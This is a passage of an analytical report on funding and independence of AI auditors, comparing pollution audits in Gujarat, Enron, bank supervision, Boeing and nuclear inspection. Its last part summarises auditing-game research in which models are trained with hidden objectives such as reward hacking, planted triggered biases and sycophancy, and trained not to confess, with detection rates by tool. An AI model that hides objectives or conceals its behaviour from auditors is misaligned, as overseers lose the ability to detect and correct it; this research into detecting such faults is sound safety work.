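The best evidence on the effects of changing how auditors are paid comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires the auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollution and sends a report to the factory and the state regulator.

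The system already had safeguards like those now proposed for AI. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certification every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify anyone who filed false reports. Even so, factories in the ordinary system reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

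Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a sample of 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the work and leave a small profit.
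- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

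The other factories continued to hire their own auditors. Late in the second year, the same colleges made unannounced measurements at a sample of these factories too, so the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the pollution from the chimneys and pipes.

In the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of factories met the limit for suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution. In the back-checks, 59 per cent of readings were over the limit. Auditors also reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, where a factory would pass without looking unusually clean. The table shows how many particulate readings fell between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

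| System | Auditors' reports just below the limit | Back-checks just below the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hires and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the ordinary system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, to roughly 5 per cent. Some false reporting remained, as the remaining gap in the table also shows.

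Some firms worked in both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when they worked under the reformed system. Their people and training were the same in both systems, so the difference came from the incentives rather than from the new system attracting more honest auditors.

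### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audit visits, pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group than in the other group. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could also have been due to chance.

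Average pollution fell because the dirtiest factories cleaned up, which fits the way the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases when a reading was less than 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70 per cent when it was over ten times the limit. Better audits changed what factories did only where a serious penalty was likely.

The emissions result is less secure than the result on reporting. Part of it comes from a few very dirty factories in the ordinary system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to believe those readings, including the factories' past violations. They also estimated benefits of $7,300 per factory against costs of $1,300, but described these figures as far from definitive.

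The trial tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. Accuracy pay started a year after the other three, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at the reformed factories had been drifting down, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. But nobody randomised that timing, and another change at the start of the second year could have contributed.

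The parts probably also depend on each other. Without assignment, factories could still shop for a lenient auditor even with a central pool, and a reputation for leniency would still win business even with back-checks. Without monitoring, auditors could simply keep the higher pay or pass it back to the client. Duflo and colleagues cite an earlier study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

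### Who funds AI evaluators now

Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AI assessment organisations were generally funded by a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier companies. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give it access to models and free tokens (the units of text that developers use to measure and charge for usage).

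Refusing fees removes the yearly margin from the first example, but METR could still lose access to models. An organisation that studies the newest models depends on developers for access, often before release. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, warn that evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings or disclosures that could endanger their future access. METR has admitted holding back some unflattering claims, which suggests that declining payment doesn't by itself guarantee full reporting.

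An evaluator can avoid this dependence when a developer publishes its model's weights. METR has tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' involvement. However, evaluators who work this way learn only about the model, not about the company's internal systems or decisions.

The income of an evaluator funded by philanthropy does not depend on any particular developer's opinion of its findings. But donors can have their own interests, as AVERI's backers at leading AI companies may. Charitable funding has also produced a small field. Brundage and colleagues estimated that the specialised workforce, including government institutes, was only a few hundred full-time staff, with 21 to 50 employees at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. The UK AI Security Institute was much larger, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in public funding.

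Most private organisations that specialise in evaluating frontier models are non-profits, but commercial firms already sell conventional security audits to developers, and some sell AI assurance. A commercial firm may be able to hire faster, but its independence depends on where its money comes from. Accenture, the consulting group that owns the AI company Faculty, has many clients outside frontier AI. Under DeAngelo's argument, those clients would support Faculty's independence. Yet a consulting group may also want to sell services to a developer, or sell the developer's products to its own clients. An adverse report could then put at risk profits much larger than the audit fee.

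### Other ways to pay

A small reform would be to require clients to pay the fee in advance. In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement with credit rating agencies that required upfront payment. Paying upfront stops a client from withholding the fee because it dislikes the result, but the client can still hire a different auditor next time.

Pooled funding would go further by having developers pay a levy into a fund run by a regulator, an industry body or an independent organisation, which would then pay the auditors. The sums need not be large. Auditing all six signatories of the White House accord once a year would cost $6 million at $1 million per audit, which Brundage and colleagues gave as the lower end for a moderate-assurance audit. If an industry body runs the fund and chooses the auditors, though, the companies still collectively choose who audits them.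 The Gujarat trial didn't test whether companies would accept a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

Brundage and colleagues, two of whom work for the AI Underwriting Company, think it is especially promising to have insurers pay auditors, because insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk. The argument is strongest for ordinary losses that a policy covers in full. If a policy pays out at most $500 million, the insurer loses the same amount whether an accident does $500 million of damage or $50 billion, so it has little financial reason to pay to find out which is more likely. If insurers compete for business, a developer could also still seek a lenient audit by choosing the insurer with the least demanding auditor.

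Business customers could also pay, particularly in regulated sectors such as health care. They want accurate information about what they are buying, and an adverse report does not directly harm them. But each customer would prefer to let the others pay and then read the result. Customers might also pay only for an audit of the product they use, leaving out systems that the developer runs internally.

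Governments can solve this problem by funding evaluations from taxes, so that the institute running them doesn't depend on fees. But as long as testing is voluntary, the institute still needs the developer to cooperate. It may also come under political pressure if the government wants its national companies to succeed. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any payment model yet because the evidence is so limited, and they cite the Gujarat trial as one of the few exceptions.

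### From 473 factories to six developers

The Gujarat result is good evidence that honest reporting depends on who hires and pays the auditor, and that certification, rotation and the threat of decertification can fail when the client does both. The researchers think every third-party audit market has the same core problem, but their solution is harder to apply to frontier AI.

Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year and 34 in the second, and more of them volunteered for the reformed system than it could use. Frontier AI has a handful of specialised organisations, each strong in a different area. If only two groups are qualified to look for deception in a model, a random draw gives the developer an even chance of getting the one it prefers. The evaluator and developer will also meet again soon, so the evaluator still has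 reason to stay on good terms with a developer that didn't choose it.

An AI auditor also has more to learn about a client than someone who samples waste water. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year where a client's affairs take time to understand. Longer assignments would suit AI companies, but they would give the auditor more time to become friendly with the staff. The Gujarat auditors spent about three days a year at each factory, so the trial provides little evidence about evaluators who work inside a company for months.

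Back-checks could be easier for AI than for pollution in one respect, because a developer can keep an exact copy of a model for a second team to test, while pollution changes from day to day. If the first team reports that the model completed 12 of 50 hacking tasks, the second can run the same tasks with the same settings. A conclusion such as "the risk of sabotage is low" is much harder to check, because two honest teams might disagree. Paying auditors for accuracy would work for test results but could do harm with conclusions like this, because auditors might report what they expect the other team to say.

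The factories' pollution was also easy to detect for anyone who took a sample. The reform led auditors to take established measurements and report the results truthfully. It didn't give them a way to find new kinds of pollutants. Similarly, changing who pays an AI evaluator won't by itself enable the evaluator to find a hidden backdoor.

Duflo and colleagues note that reputation can work better in a market with few auditors, since each audit firm has more to lose. They add that recent American history suggests this isn't enough to keep reporting reliable without a regulator. Frontier AI also has few buyers of audits, so an evaluator known for severity could lose much of its market.

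AI evaluators differ from Gujarat's factory auditors mainly in that they depend on developers for access as well as money. In Gujarat, a factory had to let the assigned auditor in, and the regulator could close a factory that submitted no audit. A central fund for AI audits would need a similar rule, so that an evaluator's future access doesn't depend on what it reports. Otherwise a developer could pay its levy in full and still deny access to an evaluator whose report it disliked.

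Pooled funding would be difficult to test with so few companies. Suppose three of six developers were randomly assigned to it and their audits all turned out more accurate than those of the other three. Chance would produce that result one time in 20 even if the funding made no difference, because there are 20 ways to choose three companies from six. Researchers could get more evidence by randomising individual assessments within each company, so that the developer chooses the evaluator for some models and an independent body chooses for others. A second team could then repeat a sample of both kinds of assessment.

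## Lessons from finance, aviation and nuclear power

Finance, aviation and nuclear power have combined companies' own checks with outside inspection for decades. Their histories are weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial because nobody randomly assigned banks or reactors to different oversight systems. The histories also overrepresent disasters, since faults that inspectors catch early often leave no public record. But official inquiries can demand emails and testimony, so they often establish who knew about a problem and why the information went no further.

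### Enron and its auditor

Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron paid Andersen $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal auditing. It was therefore judging work it had helped to design, and Enron's board had lost a source of information separate from its outside auditor.

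DeAngelo's argument about large audit firms suggests that Andersen should have been careful. The $52 million from Enron was about 0.6 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue of $9.3 billion, so covering up for Enron put almost all its other business at risk. But the partners who dealt with Enron worked in the Houston office, where Enron was a far more important client. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron, and one of them recorded that its fees might reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen removed an in-house accounting specialist, Carl Bass, from the account. He had objected to some of Enron's methods. Andersen had detected at least part of the problem and failed to report it.

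The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2002 that Andersen staff had permanent offices at Enron's headquarters, celebrated birthdays with Enron's employees and joined their ski trips. Chiodo's worry about Friday night drinks is much the same, although it's hard to say how much the friendships at Enron mattered, because Enron also paid Andersen such large fees.

A jury convicted Andersen in June 2002 of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. The threat of ruin had not kept Andersen honest, and its collapse left companies with four large auditors instead of five. AI auditing would have even fewer specialised organisations, which could make a regulator reluctant to use its harshest penalty.

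### Who audits the auditors

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but a committee of independent directors now hires and supervises them. The act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit and from running those companies' internal audits. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over after five years. Chief executives and finance chiefs must personally certify the accounts, so they can't easily claim later that they left the figures to others.

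The act also created the PCAOB, the overseer that Brundage and colleagues want to copy for AI. Before 2002, accounting firms mostly reviewed each other. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises the PCAOB, a non-profit funded by a levy on listed companies and brokers. Its inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and smaller firms at least every three years. They pick a sample of audits, read the working papers and question the staff. The public reports describe deficient audits without naming the client. Criticisms of a firm's own quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months.

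Researchers struggle to measure whether these inspections improved audits, because they rarely know the true state of a company's accounts. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. The PCAOB could not inspect some of these auditors because foreign governments kept its inspectors out. Those it could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' controls. Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices responded more strongly to unexpected earnings after inspections began, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more. Some of the improvement probably came from weak auditors leaving. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox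 (2011), in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, found that more than 600 small firms stopped auditing public companies, and that these firms had been worse auditors on average than those that stayed.

PCAOB inspectors still find many faults. They concluded that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, when the figure for the four largest firms was 20 per cent. These percentages overstate the problem in ordinary audits because the PCAOB picks many risky ones to review. A client's accounts can also be correct even when the auditor did too little work. Brundage and colleagues write that inspectors have also repeatedly raised concerns about box-checking, in which auditors follow procedures but miss a larger problem.

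Auditors have also cheated on inspections. Between 2015 and 2017, people at KPMG obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, partly by hiring PCAOB staff, and improved the paperwork for some of those audits. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty over this and over staff cheating on training exams. An AI developer that trained a model on an evaluator's private test questions would be cheating in much the same way.

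Secrecy can make it harder for outsiders to judge audit firms, even when nothing leaks. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Clive Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman (2010) found that companies choosing an auditor did not treat PCAOB reports as a useful signal of quality, and argued that outsiders knew less about audit firms than they had under the old peer reviews. The inspections may therefore have improved audits without helping anyone choose a better auditor.

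The ban on consulting is directly relevant to the new AI arrangements. According to The Standard's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic itself will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with frontier developers. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture, which was called Andersen Consulting until 2001, separated from Arthur Andersen before Enron failed.

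### Examiners inside banks

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in September 2026, he pointed to the precedent of banking, where regulators sometimes place "supervisors" alongside a bank's employees (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Anthropic developed the comparison in October, when it announced that six METR employees were now embedded at the company. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners there to spot dangerous bets in time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company admits the parallel isn't perfect.

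The largest difference between bank regulators and evaluators embedded in AI companies is their power. Julie Andersen Hill, a specialist in bank supervision and dean of the University of Wyoming's law school, compared the two in an interview recounted in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Bank regulators can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force out managers and, in extreme cases, close it. Embedded evaluators can investigate and report, but they cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. Hill thinks they resemble an internal compliance department if the company also picks them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions.

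Examiners are also less free to publish than METR is. The law keeps their reports and ratings confidential, and a bank may not reveal its own rating, though regulators do publish formal enforcement orders. Anthropic may redact only narrow categories of information from what METR publishes and has no veto over the rest. The public may therefore never hear about a change that an examiner forces a bank to make. An embedded evaluator can tell the public about a danger but may have no way to end it.

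Banks pay much of the cost of their own supervision. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges them fees based mainly on their size. These compulsory fees are a working example of the levy that some people want for AI audits.

Even so, independent funding has not prevented examiners from growing too close to banks. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed the build-up to the financial crisis. Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described examiners who deferred to the banks and a culture that discouraged them from speaking up. One interviewee claimed to have seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. The interviews took place at one institution after a crisis, when people were looking for an explanation, so they establish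 that the problem existed but not how common it was.

A larger study could separate leniency from differences between banks because US state and federal examiners take turns inspecting many of the same banks on a schedule fixed by law. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) found that federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state examiners did, though both applied the same rules. Banks in states with more lenient examiners failed more often. The study found no sign that examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of a job. State regulators seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. Rules against examiners moving to jobs at banks are still sensible, but they would not have removed this leniency.

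Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 for a different reason. The Federal Reserve's own *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) counted 31 open findings that supervisors had made about the bank's safety and soundness, about three times the number at similar banks. The supervisors had not made the bank fix these problems quickly enough before customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a single day. They had the legal powers that Hill describes but were slow to use them, which is a reason to give inspectors deadlines for escalating a finding as well as the authority to act on it.

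American regulators are now narrowing those powers. *Ready or not, bank examination is changing for good* (Campbell, 2026) describes a June 2026 proposal to reshape CAMELS, the rating system that examiners use, as one of several changes to supervision. According to FedScoop's *Financial agency rule changes leave banks open to cyber threats*, a new Federal Reserve policy lets staff treat a practice as unsafe only if it creates an abnormal probability of abnormal harm to the bank's finances. Under a rule from two other agencies, an examiner must think material harm "likely" rather than possible. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that cyber risk is hard to quantify. The same objection would be stronger in AI, because many of the worst outcomes evaluators worry about are improbable or impossible to quantify, and an inspector who had to show that they were likely could almost never act.

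The number of inspectors matters as well. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people will spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, whereas large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners. Krell works for a security vendor, so he may have a commercial interest in this view. Six people can still find something important if they choose their questions well. But if a team that size reports no problems, that shouldn't be taken as evidence that the rest of the company is in order.

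### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so it delegates much of the work to the manufacturer's employees. At Boeing, these employees represented the FAA while the company paid them. Brundage and colleagues report that Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the 737 MAX's parts. That percentage is a poor guide to the outcome, though, because one badly understood system mattered far more than thousands of brackets.

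Boeing's MCAS software could push an aircraft's nose down without the pilot asking for it. Boeing first limited it to moving the horizontal part of the tail by about 0.6 degrees. During flight testing, the company extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty readings from that sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

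The FAA had received information about MCAS, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review (2019), a panel of regulators from several countries, found in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* that Boeing had delivered it in fragments to separate groups, so hardly anybody could see what the whole system did. This is the kind of abstraction error that worries Brundage and colleagues. The FAA officials who agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual also did not know that Boeing had made it more powerful, so their approval remained in force after the design it applied to had changed.

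Congressional investigators also found a failure to report a safety problem. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. The House transportation committee's *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) found that several of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about this test, but found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 survey inside Boeing, 39 per cent of the representatives who answered perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it, which helps to explain such failures to report.

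The committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own engineers, so delegation was not the only problem. Just over 40 people in the FAA office responsible for Boeing oversaw about 1,500 company employees with delegated powers. An outside body with so few staff depends on what insiders choose to report to it.

In December 2020 Congress limited the delegation of safety-critical features, gave the FAA more control over who could represent it, and strengthened whistleblower protection. These reforms dealt mainly with design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back four bolts. The FAA then reviewed 89 aspects of Boeing's production, and the company failed 33. The previous scandal had not drawn attention to production.

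Internal auditors at AI developers are in a similar position to Boeing's representatives. The Boeing case is an argument for letting these auditors report findings directly to an outside body, without a manager's approval, and for counting how often they do so.

### Two sets of nuclear inspectors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American reactors since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They have free access to the plant, may not own shares in its operator, and usually move on within seven years. Fees from the industry cover most of the NRC's budget, but operators have no say in who inspects their plants. The NRC publishes inspection reports and colour-coded ratings, except on security matters, and can order a reactor to shut down.

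The nuclear industry added its own inspectors after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that year and fund it through dues. Roughly every two years, a team that includes experienced staff from other companies spends about two weeks at a plant and rates it from 1 to 5. INPO keeps the reports confidential because it believes operators will then speak more frankly. It shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, who learn how their plants compare. The industry's mutual insurer also uses the ratings to set premiums, so a bad rating makes insurance more expensive.

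The utilities accepted this because an accident at any one plant could have closed them all, which is why Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Rees also describes the limits of peer pressure. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room, and INPO's president then wrote to the utility's directors about its management's failings. The top executives left the following year. INPO's private criticism had much more effect once a public regulator had acted.

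This supports the view of Graham Steele, a former US Treasury official, that self-regulatory bodies should have a narrow role in AI, under public oversight (*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*; Steele, 2026).

### The hole at Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio found a hole the size of a football in the lid of the pressure vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining remained, about three-eighths of an inch thick and designed to resist corrosion rather than hold pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

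The corrosion had been developing for years while the NRC had resident inspectors at the plant and INPO sent visiting teams. The signs included rust particles that kept clogging filters in the building's radiation monitors and boric acid that staff repeatedly had to clean off the air coolers. In 2000, workers photographed rust-coloured deposits flowing from the lid. The NRC's inspector general later found that agency staff had learned of the deposits that year without recognising what they meant. Engineers across the industry tended to believe that boric acid would dry out on such a hot surface and do little damage.

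The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have found the corrosion. The NRC had regarded Davis-Besse as a good performer and relied on inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant. FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, later admitted that employees had knowingly misled the NRC about past inspections of the lid, and its nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC also imposed a fine of more than $5 million.

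Two inspectors help much less when both can make the same mistake. The chance that both miss a fault is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose two inspectors of a plant each miss 30 per cent of its serious faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). If both trust the plant's records and share a theory of corrosion, the second might miss 80 per cent of the faults that the first missed, and together they would miss 24 per cent (0.3 × 0.8). These numbers are invented, but the same problem arises whenever an AI developer gives several outside groups the same documents and the same version of a model. The developer would gain more from a group that started from different evidence, such as raw training logs or interviews that the company hadn't arranged.

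The NRC also had a chance to act sooner. In late 2001, after cracks were found at similar reactors, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse down for inspection, but the agency let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the cost to FirstEnergy had strongly influenced this decision, a conclusion the NRC disputed. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. The NRC later ordered regular inspections of reactor lids and changed its inspectors' training, and INPO asked every plant to examine its safety culture.

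### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who inspects | Who pays | What the public sees | What failed | Main reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audits | Private accounting firms; since 2002 the PCAOB inspects the firms | The company pays the auditor; listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB | Audit opinions; part of the PCAOB's findings | Andersen kept quiet about Enron | Limits on consulting, independent audit committees, PCAOB |
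| Bank supervision | Government examiners, some resident | Largely the banks, through compulsory fees | Formal enforcement orders, but not ratings or reports | Deference before 2008; slow action on Silicon Valley Bank | Tougher rules after 2008, some of which regulators are now loosening |
| Aircraft certification | Manufacturer's staff, with a small FAA office above them | The manufacturer pays its staff; the government funds the FAA | The approval, but little of the evidence | Boeing's representatives and the FAA missed or did not pass on the danger of MCAS | Limits on delegation, protection for whistleblowers |
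| NRC inspection | Resident government inspectors | Mostly the industry, through compulsory fees | Most reports and ratings | Davis-Besse | Required lid inspections, better training |
| INPO review | Industry staff and peers from other plants | Member utilities | Almost nothing | Davis-Besse | More attention to safety culture |

Neither public funding, compulsory fees nor inspectors based permanently on site guaranteed a good inspection. In every arrangement in the table, an inspector saw part of the problem, or could have seen it, before the public did.

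### How far the analogy goes

These industries had three advantages that frontier AI lacks. They had agreed standards, such as accounting rules and limits on leaks from a reactor. Their failures were measurable, such as a company running out of cash or a hole in a reactor's steel lid. Their products also changed slowly. The first 737 flew in 1967, and Davis-Besse had been running for more than 20 years when the hole appeared. AI developers may replace a model within months. Brundage and colleagues report that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with one, compared with months for certifying an aircraft.

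The failures above happened largely where these industries' advantages over frontier AI were weakest. Enron used novel deals that the accounting rules covered poorly. Boeing changed MCAS after much of the review was done. The inspectors at Davis-Besse didn't expect that kind of corrosion, and Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in days. Auditors of frontier AI face conditions like these most of the time, so these cases may be a better guide than the industries' ordinary record, which is much safer. But there are only a handful of cases, and all are famous because they went wrong.

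Lessons about conflicts of interest and authority carry over well because they don't require anyone to know how to measure AI risk. A firm shouldn't audit work it helped to design. Employees who find a fault need a way to report it without going through their managers. Inspectors need original evidence as well as the company's summaries, and someone must be able to force a repair by a fixed date. A developer could adopt most of these rules now. The last is the hardest to adopt voluntarily, since a company that gives an outsider the power to stop a release can usually revoke it.

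Only part of the PCAOB model would work for AI audits. PCAOB inspectors can call an audit deficient because a professional standard sets out what the auditor should have done. An overseer of AI audits could already check whether evaluators kept proper records, disclosed their conflicts and ran the tests they reported. It couldn't say with the same authority that their judgment about sabotage risk was wrong. If it started issuing deficiency rates before there was agreement on methods, evaluators would probably learn to focus on their paperwork.

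The AI industry would find it hard to copy INPO. Most utilities in 1979 had regional monopolies and lost nothing by showing another utility how they ran a plant, whereas AI developers compete for the same customers and guard their training methods. The presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered a similar body for offshore drilling and noted in *Deep Water* (2011) that oil companies would worry about their proprietary technology. AI companies do share some of the utilities' fear that one company's disaster will lead to new rules for all of them. That fear may be enough to get them to exchange incident reports, but probably not to let a competitor's engineers inspect their operations for two weeks.

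Linking reviews to insurance also worked partly because nuclear insurers covered a small number of similar plants, each with a long operating record. An AI insurer would be pricing the risk of a model that might be obsolete before the policy came up for renewal.

The analogy is weakest when it comes to learning from accidents. After Davis-Besse, the NRC could inspect the lids of dozens of similar reactors that would still be running years later. When an evaluator discovers how one AI model hid a dangerous ability, the next model may hide it differently. The finding is still useful, but the evaluator has to check whether the old test works on the new model before relying on it.

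## Controlled tests of what auditors can detect

Researchers can measure how often auditors find a fault by planting one. They train a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to auditors who don't know what the fault is, and compare the auditors' findings with the planted fault. These experiments, called auditing games, isolate the first factor in DeAngelo's definition, the probability of detection. A real audit can't measure that probability because nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults.

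### A hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a language model a hidden objective of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the scoring that guides a model's training. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model, and three found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). The team that failed had only black-box access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho contrast this team with one that succeeded using the model's weights and training data.

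The result fits the argument for deeper access, but four teams is a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance of it being the black-box team. The black-box team may also have been less skilled or less lucky than the others.

People can't replay the game once they know the answer, so Anthropic gave the same model to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, but the success rate rose to 42 per cent when Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools, which analyse a model's internal workings, were key to finding the objective.

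This is further evidence that access to internals and training data helps, at least on this model. But Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agents, so their success rates may be inflated. The agents also sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people wouldn't, so the tools that helped them may not be the ones that would help a human auditor most.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

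In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues repeat the exercise with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only when triggered. For example, one model subtly favours Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they are Anthropic researchers.

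Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained half the models on 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers or a stronger method that also penalised confessions. Before this second stage of training, the models trained on documents admitted their behaviour in response to about 51 per cent of test prompts. After the stronger training, they did so for about 2 per cent.

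The auditor was an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. It submitted ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This rule is generous, because a real auditor who gave a developer ten guesses, nine of them wrong, would not have established much.

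| Tools added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Batches of conversations in which the model writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Batches of prompts with the first words of the answer already supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated tester that holds many conversations with a model | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to push it towards honesty | 22.3% |

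The three best tools are black-box tools, but ordinary chat access isn't enough to use them. The agent's basic chat tools resemble what most commercial interfaces offer. Continuing raw text or writing the user's side requires the developer to let the auditor bypass the chat format, which the developer could do without revealing weights or activations.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but did worse than chat alone on models that had received the stronger training against confession. Raw text continuation, one of the best black-box tools, succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

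The easiest group had learned its behaviours from documents, and the most successful tool works by having a model continue a document, so part of that success probably comes from how the researchers planted the faults. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that faults planted through this kind of narrow training may leave clearer traces than faults that develop during a model's main training. A more capable agent might have found more, though. The 58 per cent figure is useful for comparing tools on these models, but not for estimating the share of real faults an audit would catch.

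### When a good tool doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without the agent and asked another AI model whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour. Several tools that produced good evidence in this test did little to help the agent, a mismatch the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

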